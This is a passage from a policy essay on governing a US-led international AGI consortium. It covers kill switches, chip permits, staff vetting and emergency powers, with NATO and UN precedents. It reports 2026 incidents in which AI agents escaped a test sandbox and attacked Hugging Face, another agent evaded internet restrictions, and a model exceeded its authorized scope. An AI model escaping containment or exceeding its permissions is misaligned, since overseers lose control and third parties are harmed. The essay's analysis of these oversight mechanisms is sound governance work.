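A data centre in Germany would be more independent than Columbus because it would have its own electricity and could keep running for a while if the United States cut it off. It would be less independent if it needed constant contact with American software and staff. The allies' best protection would be a mutual dependence like Russia's, in which the American half also needed something from theirs. For example, the consortium could store essential parts of its training software and data only at allied sites, although engineers who had used them could probably rebuild them.

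### How many founders should it take to stop the project?

MacAskill proposes kill switches as a safeguard against an American seizure. The leadership of every founding member would have "access" to them, but he does not specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. The draft treaty has no clause on kill switches.

A switch that any founder could use alone would make halts common. Suppose that each of the nine founders has an independent 2% chance of using it in a given year, whether from fear, error or domestic politics. The chance of at least one halt is

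1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17% a year. Over ten years it rises to 84%. Requiring two founders to act together cuts the yearly figure to 1.3%.

A higher requirement also makes the switch less useful against a seizure. The table includes two invented cases in which the United States seizes its data centres. In the first, each of the eight allies has a 60% chance of being willing to use the switch. In the second, the United States has frightened the allies, and the chance falls to 20%.

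| Founders needed | Yearly chance of an ordinary halt | Chance of stopping a seizure, allies 60% willing | Chance of stopping a seizure, allies 20% willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.9% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 95% | 20% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 32% | 0.1% |

Requiring two or three founders to use the switch looks like the best choice on these numbers. Requiring six, as MacAskill would for decrypting the weights, would make the switch almost useless against a leader that could intimidate its allies.

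The calculation assumes that the founders decide independently, and they probably would not. One alarming test result could frighten several governments at once, so ordinary halts would be more common under the stricter rules than the table shows. American threats would also reach all the allies at the same time. Both problems narrow the differences between the rows but do not remove the advantage of requiring a second founder.

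Two further arguments count against a switch that one founder can use alone. First, a founder with less than 2% of the equity could threaten to stop the whole project unless it got its way on an unrelated question. Second, the United States could disable the controls at its own sites and then use its switch to shut down the allied half, leaving itself with the only working machines. If the switch required two founders, the United States would have to persuade an ally to help.

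### Who would hold the keys?

A kill switch in the United States would have to work against the people guarding the building. An ordinary switch that sends a "stop" command would fail if they disconnected the network cable first. A more robust design would make the chips stop unless they received regular permission to continue:

1. The manufacturer builds a check into each chip that ordinary software cannot change.
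2. Each week, the founders use their secret digital keys to sign a permit.
3. The chip confirms that enough founders have signed, and works for another week.
4. If no valid permit arrives, the chip stops.

Disconnecting the network would then stop the work instead of protecting it. If any three of the nine founders could halt the project by refusing to sign, seven would have to sign for it to continue. A short-lived permit could let a broken computer in one capital interrupt the project, while a longer-lasting one would give a state that seized the data centre more time to use the models or copy their weights.

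No large AI data centre is known to work this way. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them. Its customers would also worry about who else could turn off their machines. For now, a kill switch at a data centre would mostly be a circuit breaker or an administrator's account, and the host state could easily seize either.

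Location checks are closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had developed software of this kind that data-centre owners could choose to install. Such checks would help to catch smuggling, but they would not detect the United States seizing a data centre, because the chips would not have moved.

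Checking how chips are used is harder. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The method protects commercial secrets because it shows the auditor only whether a chip is in use, but for the same reason it could not distinguish an approved training run from a forbidden one on the same machines. Belfield's plan for an international agreement on chips puts a registry and random audits before any controls on the chips themselves, which seems the right order given the state of the technology.

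The hardest problem with permits is that somebody has to be able to update the chips. Nvidia, an American company, signs the low-level software that its chips will accept. If Nvidia alone could issue an update that removed the check, the US government could order it to do so, and the founders' keys would be useless. Updates would therefore need the founders' signatures as well. Engineers from several countries would have to inspect the design before manufacture, and inspectors would have to look for tampering afterwards, because a state that held the chips for long enough might find a way to alter them.

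Even a perfect system of this kind would cover only the chips the consortium bought with the check built in. American data centres outside the project would keep running without anyone's permission.

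## Security clearance of staff

A founding state that could halt the project by refusing to sign a permit would need people inside the project who could see and understand the work, so that it knew when to refuse. In Belfield's plan, American security agencies would vet the staff, so they would have a large say over who those people were.

### From nomination to access

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Before a cleared person can see a particular document, whoever controls it must also agree that the person has a "need to know", meaning that the job requires it. Agencies put their most sensitive work into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. The wartime atomic bomb project used compartments to give British and Canadian scientists access to only some parts of the work.

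Access also depends on nationality. American agencies normally give full clearances only to American citizens, though a foreigner with rare skills can get limited access. Allied officials usually hold a clearance from their own government, and the American agency then decides what to show them. No foreigner may read a document marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals"), whatever their clearance. Another marking lists the countries whose citizens may read a document.

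If the consortium copied American practice, an allied engineer would need to get through six steps.

| Step | Who decides | How the engineer can fail to get access |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination to a post | The founder and the operating company | The company has no suitable post |
| Background check | The vetting state's investigators | The check has no firm deadline |
| Clearance decision | The vetting state's security officials | They refuse, and keep some or all of their reasons secret |
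| Entry to a compartment | The official in charge of it | The official sees no need to know |
| Reading a test result | The result's author | The author marks it NOFORN |
| Continuing review | The vetting state | It suspends access during an inquiry |

American citizens have some protection at the third step. An agency that refuses a clearance must give its reasons in as much detail as national security permits, and the applicant can appeal within the government. But officials resolve doubts in favour of security, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. There is no comparable appeal against the need-to-know decisions in the next two steps. An allied engineer might never receive a formal refusal, because the agency can decline to share information without issuing one.

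A delay is even harder to challenge than a refusal, because there is no decision to appeal. A first top-secret clearance can easily take eight months. If the project finished a new model every four months, an engineer who waited that long for clearance would miss the tests of two models.

### A vote without an engineer

Engineers on the training team notice problems before anyone writes a report, so a founder with nobody on the team would depend on what others chose to write down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting system for a project run by the US government alone. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk-monitoring team. A consortium could copy this system and send every report to the allied board members. Those members still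 could not check the reports if the auditors and risk analysts were all American and their working papers were marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals).

Suppose Japan has a seat on the board and must vote on deploying a model. Twelve engineers, none of them Japanese, have tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks. Japan nominated an engineer six months ago and has heard nothing since. The board receives a two-page summary concluding that the model is safe. The full results describe weaknesses in real networks, so the test group has marked them NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals).

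Japan's officials think in advance that there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. They believe an honest test would pass every safe model, and would also pass a dangerous one 10% of the time by mistake. If they trust the summary, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

Now suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the summary would say "safe" whatever the tests found. A dangerous model would then pass 28% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 20%), and the chance that this one is dangerous rises to about 3%. All these numbers are invented, but they show that a fairly small amount of distrust can nearly triple the risk a member sees in the same report.

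If Japan were willing to accept a 2% risk, it would vote against a model that it would have approved had its own engineer been in the test group. Under MacAskill's six-founder rule, Japan and three other doubtful founders could block deployment. The United States would therefore have a reason to let allied engineers into the test group when it needed their governments' votes. It would have much less reason to do so on ordinary questions, which it could settle alone.

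### Loyalty checks at the United Nations

The United States has used security checks to influence who works for the United Nations. The UN Charter forbids members to influence the staff, and the Secretary-General appoints them. But the headquarters is in New York, and figures in a United Nations (1953) report on personnel policy imply that about 1,600 of the 3,356 people who worked there were Americans.

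In 1952 a federal grand jury and a Senate subcommittee investigated American employees of the United Nations for communist ties. Some of them refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, consulted an American, a British and a Belgian lawyer, who advised him to dismiss active members of the US Communist Party, TIME reported. In one case that later reached a UN tribunal, Lie told an employee to answer the American authorities' questions or lose his post.

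President Truman made the checks routine on 9 January 1953. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) gives the text of his order with later amendments, under which the procedure was as follows:

1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of each American whom he employed or was considering.
2. American officials searched government files. If they found "derogatory information", the FBI carried out a full investigation.
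3. If the FBI's report was also unfavourable, a Loyalty Board of American officials offered the person a hearing. It then decided whether there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the United States.
4. The State Department passed the Board's opinion to the Secretary-General, with as much of the reasoning as the Board thought security allowed.

The opinion was only advisory, but the Board could send damaging information to the Secretary-General at any stage, including before the hearing. According to a U.S. State Department record, the Board intended to do this for existing employees only when the rest of the investigation seemed unlikely to change the result. The record describes a different approach for applicants, because the Secretary-General had more freedom to act on information about them.

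Twenty-one of the Americans who lost their jobs appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which ruled for 11 of them in August 1953. It awarded compensation to seven and ordered the UN to reinstate the other four. The new Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, refused to take the four back, so the tribunal awarded them compensation too. The awards totaled $180,000, according to TIME's *Defeat for the U.S.*

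The United States asked the General Assembly to overrule the tribunal. In 1953 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to withhold the compensation the tribunal had awarded, and in July 1954 the judges ruled nine to three that it did not (Papers Past, *Dismissals by UN*).

Lie dismissed the employees under pressure from American investigators and on the advice of his own lawyers, which is closer to informal control than to a formal veto. The Loyalty Board's findings played no part, since it had not sent the Secretary-General a single opinion by November 1953. The tribunal was independent and the employees had strong contracts, yet the 11 who won got money instead of their jobs. An allied government would gain even less from such a late victory, because it still would not know what had happened in the tests that a compensated engineer had missed.

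The checks continued for decades and spread to other organizations. Breyer (1984), in *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, describes an agreement under which the World Health Organization (WHO) had screened American applicants since 1953. WHO apparently had no such agreement with any other country. David Ozonoff, a doctor, passed an investigation lasting several months before working for WHO in the early 1970s. When he applied again, WHO would not proceed until he went through another. Breyer's court ruled that the order violated the right to free speech when the government applied it to people seeking work at WHO.

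Delays in clearance could also block an appointment. William Hinton, who wrote books about China, advised a UN grasslands project there and received clearances in 1980, 1981 and 1982. His next request went unanswered for more than a year. The UN agency told him it could not complete his appointment without the American report, and he lost the job for 1983. He sued, and the clearance arrived eight days after a conference with the judge.

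In *Hinton v. Devine*, Judge Troutman (1986) found the delay inexplicable. He struck down the order on 8 April 1986, partly because it never defined "loyalty" or "derogatory information". His injunction, quoted in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, barred the government from advising international organizations about any American's loyalty. The ruling removed the programme's legal basis after 33 years, but the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board (2003) still had rules in the federal code 17 years later.

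The National Archives reports that investigators linked very few people to communist groups, and that by 1975 the FBI thought the main problem at the UN was Russian staff rather than Americans. The programme may have deterred some spies from applying, but it probably deterred other people too. Ozonoff told the court that it discouraged him from joining organizations and expressing his opinions.

The UN programme is good evidence that a state can shape an international staff through advice and delay, without a vote. It is weaker evidence about how the United States would treat allied engineers, because it applied to Americans. Other governments also sent the UN damaging information about their own nationals. But Ozonoff and Hinton won in American courts because the US Constitution protected them, and a Dutch engineer who never passed an American background check would have a much weaker case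 there.

### Arms-export law as a second gate

An engineer with a clearance may still need an export licence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control American weapons and the technical data about them. If an American engineer explains controlled data to a German colleague in California, the law treats the conversation as an export to Germany and to any other country where the colleague is a citizen. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so two people with the same passport and the same job may have different access.

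ITAR does not cover ordinary commercial AI software, but it could cover a version that the project adapted for weapons design or military cyber operations, along with that version's test results. The State Department decides disputed cases. An American official could therefore keep results from the allies by refusing them a clearance, denying their need to know or insisting on a licence.

Intelsat's members had a treaty right to free access to inventions, technical data and information. But Intelsat itself had difficulty getting data on military satellites, and it could not share what American law kept it from receiving. Forethought suggests that an AGI project could avoid this problem by limiting membership to the Five Eyes, or by giving a few founders full technical access and later members less.

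Limiting clearance to Five Eyes countries would be a problem for MacAskill's plan because it would exclude the four founding members that supply chips. These four would have the least access to the work despite having the most bargaining power. They could demand full access before committing their supplies, but American agencies would find it easier to reach an agreement with countries whose intelligence services they already know well.

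The United States can loosen its arms-export rules, known as ITAR, for close allies, as it did under AUKUS, the security partnership it announced with Australia and Britain in 2021. Since September 2024, approved organizations in the three countries have been able to exchange many ITAR-controlled items and data with each other without a separate licence for each transfer. The exemption does not cover technologies on a State Department list, and people who handle classified data still need clearances.

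The AUKUS exemption from American export controls took three years and an act of Congress. Australia also had to tighten its export laws, bringing them closer to the American ones, to gain easier access to American technology. AUKUS covers only two of MacAskill's eight junior founders. Canada has an older exemption with different limits, but the other five have nothing comparable. A consortium that needed results quickly would have to write an exemption for all eight into its treaty and ask Congress to pass it before work began.

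### Foreign-born staff in American laboratories

Strict nationality rules would also exclude many people who now build AI in the United States. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among those at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, it named 11 new researchers. The New York Times reported that all 11 were immigrants and that seven were born in China.

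These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because some immigrants have become American citizens. MacroPolo also counted university researchers, and Meta's 11 recruits are too few to represent the industry. Still, a project that admitted only citizens would probably lose many of its best candidates. The leading state would want exceptions, and could choose which foreigners to make them for. It might admit a Chinese-born engineer whom the operating company needed while making an allied government's nominee wait.

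The laboratories have tightened their own security too. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted access to its most sensitive work. While the company was developing one model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had permission to know about it. OpenAI set these restrictions itself, so a government clearance would not have got anyone into such a group. The allies would have to negotiate access with the operating company as well as the vetting state.

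### The case for strict vetting

If one of its engineers copied the model weights for a rival state, the project could lose its lead in an afternoon, and punishing the engineer would not restore it. The theft would harm every member, so the allies have their own reasons to want staff checked carefully.

Recent evidence supports the concern. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND by September 2024. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections for its model weights, but did not require them to stop sophisticated insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing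 systems.

Sharing the work among nine countries could make theft easier, because a foreign intelligence service would look for the member with the weakest checks. The vetting state may also have honest reasons not to explain its decisions. If it told a nominee that an informant had seen him meeting a Russian officer, the Russians might identify the informant.

Suppose each person able to copy the weights has an independent 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 39% with 500 such people (1 − 0.999^500) and 4.9% with 50. This is a strong argument for limiting how many people can copy the weights.

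Adding one engineer from each of the eight junior founders would raise the figure for 50 people to 5.6%. Even if each of these eight were five times as likely as the others to steal the weights, the figure would rise only to 8.6%. The added risk is real, but the members could avoid most of it by letting the allied engineers test the model through a monitored connection that did not let them copy the weights. The danger of theft therefore justifies strict limits on who can reach the weights. It is a much weaker reason to keep allied engineers out of the test group, although some test results, such as a working method for making a weapon, would be dangerous even without the weights.

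Vetting also fails to catch some spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for Moscow from 1985 to 1994. So a project that relied on clearances alone would be unsafe even if every engineer were American.

### Alternatives to vetting by one state

Under mutual recognition, each founder would clear its own citizens and the others would accept the result, roughly as NATO members already do. This is quick, and it stops the leading state from directly refusing another founder's engineer. But it makes the project's security depend on the weakest national vetting agency. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm of passing NATO secrets to Russia. He had run the defence ministry department that protected classified information. Even with mutual recognition, whoever runs each compartment would still decide which cleared staff need access to it.

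A joint vetting office would let investigators from several founders examine every candidate by the same standard. The share of candidates it rejected would depend heavily on its voting rule. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance of objecting to any candidate, and one objection were enough, the office would turn away 37% of candidates. If two objections were required, it would turn away 7%. The United States might withhold its intelligence files, but the office could then proceed without them. A joint office would probably be the best long-term arrangement, though it would take time to build and the United States would be reluctant to give up its own vetting of people working on its territory.

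Requiring reasons for refusals and allowing appeals would be easier to add. If the reasons had to stay secret, the consortium could follow Britain and Canada, where a lawyer with a clearance can see secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who cannot. The UN cases suggest that the appeal body would need the power to order both access and compensation within weeks. It should also hear complaints about compartments and NOFORN markings, because the vetting state could otherwise grant an engineer a clearance and later use these restrictions to keep them out.

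The most direct solution to the problem in the Japanese example would be to guarantee each founder a post for one engineer in the group that tests models, with access to the full results. The guarantee would achieve little if the vetting state could keep the post empty by delaying clearance. Each founder could reduce that risk by having several candidates cleared in advance. If a founder put forward three candidates, each with an independent 20% chance of refusal, the chance of all three being refused would be under 1%. But extra candidates would not help if the vetting state wanted to exclude that founder.

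The treaty could deter a state from deliberately delaying clearances by making delay work against its own interests. For example, it could bar the board from approving a model until each founder's engineer had seen the results or that founder had waived the requirement. An unexplained delay in clearing an engineer would then delay the model too. A founder might abuse this rule by nominating somebody it knew the others could not accept, so each would need to offer a choice of candidates, and a neutral panel would have to settle disputes quickly. The rule would also apply only to decisions that reached the board, so the treaty would have to require board approval for internal use of a model.

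## Emergency authority over deployment

In an emergency, nobody would want the board to wait for every founder's engineer to see the test results. If a model seemed to be attacking a power grid, someone would act at once. The other members would learn the reasons only afterward, and might never learn them.

Stone's theory predicts overrides most strongly in this situation. The leading state would care intensely about the outcome and could not have foreseen the details well enough to write them into the treaty. The members would have no time to vote, and secrecy would make it hard for them to tell a real danger from a pretext.

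The earlier model gives a rough idea of the effect. In that model, a political penalty of 85 limited overrides to 15% of periods. If an emergency means that the leading state's stake is always at least 50 out of 100, the same penalty allows overrides in 30% of periods. If the allies also partly believe the excuse, so the penalty falls to 60, overrides rise to 80% of periods.

### What an emergency power contains

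A treaty would have to settle four things, and it need not give them all to the same people:

- who can declare an emergency, and on what evidence
- what that person may then do, such as halting a training run, cutting off users or putting a model to work
- how long the measures last before someone has to renew them
- who reviews the decision afterwards, and what they can do if it was wrong

The answer to the second question matters most because a mistaken decision to use a model may do permanent harm, for example if the model disables another country's networks. A mistaken stop wastes time and money, but engineers can usually restart the model.

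Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm from failing to act on a real danger, and C the harm from acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if

p > C/(C + H).

Suppose H is 98. If a needless stop does 2 units of harm (C = 2), stopping makes sense whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%. If needlessly using the model does as much harm as inaction would (C = 98), the chance has to be above 50%. One engineer's alarm might therefore be enough to justify a stop, but using the model requires much better evidence, and the other members have good reason to want to see it.

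### What the Hugging Face attack shows about time

The usual argument for letting one state act alone is that a board would be too slow. An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of how fast a board would need to be. According to OpenAI (2026), it was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that separated the test from the internet, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them with the test.

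| Date in July 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI finds the flaw that its agents had used to get out | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realizes that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the incident to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose it was. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that the system was its own. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen passwords and other credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realized that the two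 companies were investigating the same incident.

A consortium board that could gather two-thirds of its votes within a day of learning the cause would have voted on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face itself had stopped the attack. A single official with full emergency powers would have done little better, because that official would also have had to wait for OpenAI to work out what had happened.

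This weakens the argument that emergencies require a powerful leading state. The engineers watching a runaway model and the defenders of whatever it attacks are best placed to stop it quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff as well as leaders should be able to trigger an emergency pause. A consortium could give that right to engineers of every nationality.

Her proposal for urgent reports would also help. She models them on CRITIC, an American system for warning the president and other top officials of national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A consortium could build a similar system that reached all nine founding governments at the same moment. But in 1979, the date of the most detailed public account, only the National Security Agency could send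 a CRITIC message to its final recipients. An American agency with the same role in a consortium could delay the allies' copies.

One attack is weak evidence about how others would go. Hugging Face had a capable security team, but a hospital or water company might need a government's help. An attack that did permanent damage in its first hour would leave no time for any of these arrangements.

### Who held back frontier models in 2026

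Apart from one case in June, the developers themselves made the main decisions to hold back frontier models in 2026.

| Month | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days under the order |
| July | OpenAI | An unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face attack | No end date given |
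| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given |

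OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's August pauses in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The September pause followed an incident on 20 September in which, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

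These decisions are fairly good evidence that a company will stop work even at some disadvantage to itself, but weaker evidence that it would do so if a long pause threatened its lead. The August pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, on 3 September.

The company also decided when to restart the model. In a consortium, a restart could be as important as the original deployment, but managers might treat it as the last step in fixing a technical problem. If the United States wanted the model back in use quickly, it could press the company to declare the problem solved. The treaty should therefore specify who can approve a restart.

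### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Both were offline three days later. The US government had ordered part of the suspension, and Anthropic carried out the rest because it saw no other way to comply.

The order was a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to cut off every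 customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. in Washington and complained that it gave no specific details of the security concern. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at about 90 minutes. The Miami Herald reported that the letter also threatened "prompt" criminal and civil penalties.

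Anthropic later said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion. Anthropic also says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

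Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the bureau acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also said that such a letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. One department could therefore cut off worldwide access to a model without the agreement of any other department or any ally.

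Selected American organizations regained access first. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

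This case complicates the distinction between stopping a model and using one, because an order that stops only foreigners leaves the leading state as the model's only user. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so Americans lost access too. A consortium that had vetted all its staff would know everyone's nationality, so the same order could lock out the allied engineers within minutes while their American colleagues kept working.

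The allies noticed how dependent they were. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports alarm among politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, some of whom called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In Stone's theory, this kind of political damage limits overrides. It may have shortened the suspension, but Anthropic's new filter and its talks with the government explain the timing at least as well.

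### American powers over a developer

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security notes that the department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

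The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those military intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

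Lawyers also doubted that using a model through the internet is an "export", because the user receives answers but never the weights or the source code. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote access to software as outside its rules, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's authority to cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes one possible reply, that foreigners could use a model's answers to train a copy of it. The essay notes that the rules exclude finished programs even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

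According to the same essay, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have given the president an even weaker basis, partly because it protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

These doubts did not help anyone when the order was issued on 12 June. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office raised questions six days after the order, and a customer with employees in Canada sued after 11 days. The department withdrew the order a week after that. A government with uncertain legal authority can still keep an order in force for a few weeks, which might be all the time it needs in an AGI project.

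Sometimes the government did not need to issue an order. On the day the government partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit models if they did not follow it. This is close to informal control, since companies are formally free to refuse but an official reminds them what might happen if they do.

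The government had more trouble when it wanted to use a model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to supply a version of its model without the guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. The label punished the company but did not give the Pentagon the model it wanted.

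The Defense Production Act might let the government go further by compelling a company to accept a contract. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a literal reading of the act would also let the president control the distribution of computing resources, perhaps enough to prevent other frontier training. She warns that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts. On the evidence of 2026, the United States can stop an American developer's model within hours, but forcing an unwilling developer to build or adapt one is much harder. That difficulty would protect the allies only until the project finished a model that American officials could run without the company's help.

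### How NATO shares nuclear weapons

NATO has faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Its European members wanted some control over nuclear weapons that might decide their survival, while the United States wanted to keep the decision to use them. Under the resulting arrangement, allies could never order the weapons' use themselves, though they could sometimes refuse to take part.

Independent researchers estimate that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard them in peacetime. In a war, allied pilots could carry some of them on allied aircraft, but only after the American president had authorized their use.

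Custody was once looser. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry nearby. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The locks were fairly simple at first and later became electronic. They keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code that the United States controls. This helps prevent an ally or a thief from using a weapon without American consent, but it gives allies no way to stop a president who has the codes.

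A dual-key system gave Britain a real veto over some weapons. From 1959 to 1963 it hosted 60 American Thor missiles, and each needed a British officer's key to launch it and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. But Britain could not use its keys to stop missiles or bombers based elsewhere, and it had already lost its wartime veto over American use of the bomb.

| Weapons | What the ally could block | What the ally could not start |
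|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | Their launch | A nuclear strike with them |
| American bombs assigned to allied aircraft | The use of its own aircraft, pilots and bases | The release of the bombs |
| American missiles on submarines or in the United States | Nothing | Anything |

The allies also have a right to be consulted before the United States uses nuclear weapons, but the American promise, made in 1962, applies only if time and circumstances permit. NATO now says that a nuclear mission needs the approval of its Nuclear Planning Group, in which allied defence ministers discuss nuclear policy, as well as authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. Nobody has tested this procedure in a war, and no NATO body could physically prevent a president from using American forces alone.

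Two crises suggest that the allies could expect little consultation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised Moscow to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and did not tell the Turkish government. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including those in Europe, without consulting its allies first. Both decisions could have affected whether the allies were attacked, even though neither involved firing a weapon.

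The United States did propose something closer to joint ownership. Under its plan for a Multilateral Force, 25 surface ships with mixed crews from several NATO countries would have carried 200 Polaris missiles. The participants would have shared the cost, but the United States would have kept a veto over launching the missiles. West Germany was interested, France was opposed, and Britain was reluctant. The Soviet Union objected to giving Germans any share in nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan in December 1964, and it soon collapsed.

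Mixed crews could not resolve the problem of the American veto. If the United States kept it, the allies would be paying for a fleet they could not use without American consent, but Congress was unlikely to agree to give up the veto. The allies instead accepted the Nuclear Planning Group, which gave them information and a say in plans before a crisis.

An AGI consortium might reach the same compromise. Allied staff in a shared data centre could refuse to run a model there, but that would not stop a copy from running in Virginia. The allies would have more influence if they negotiated in advance which emergency uses were acceptable and made sure their officials knew what the models could do.

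The comparison with nuclear weapons probably makes the allies' position look better than it would be. Other states would know if a nuclear weapon had been used, and fear of retaliation discourages everyone from using one. But a state could secretly use a model for months to find weaknesses in foreign networks or speed up its own research, and call each step defensive.

### Limits that would survive an emergency

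One objection to any limit on emergency power is that it could delay the response to a real accident. This objection is much stronger against some limits than others.

Emergency measures could **expire automatically** after a fixed period. This wouldn't delay the initial response, but it could allow a dangerous model to be restarted too soon. A three-day stop would have ended well before OpenAI understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Two weeks would be more sensible for a stop, while emergency permission to use a model could expire after a day.

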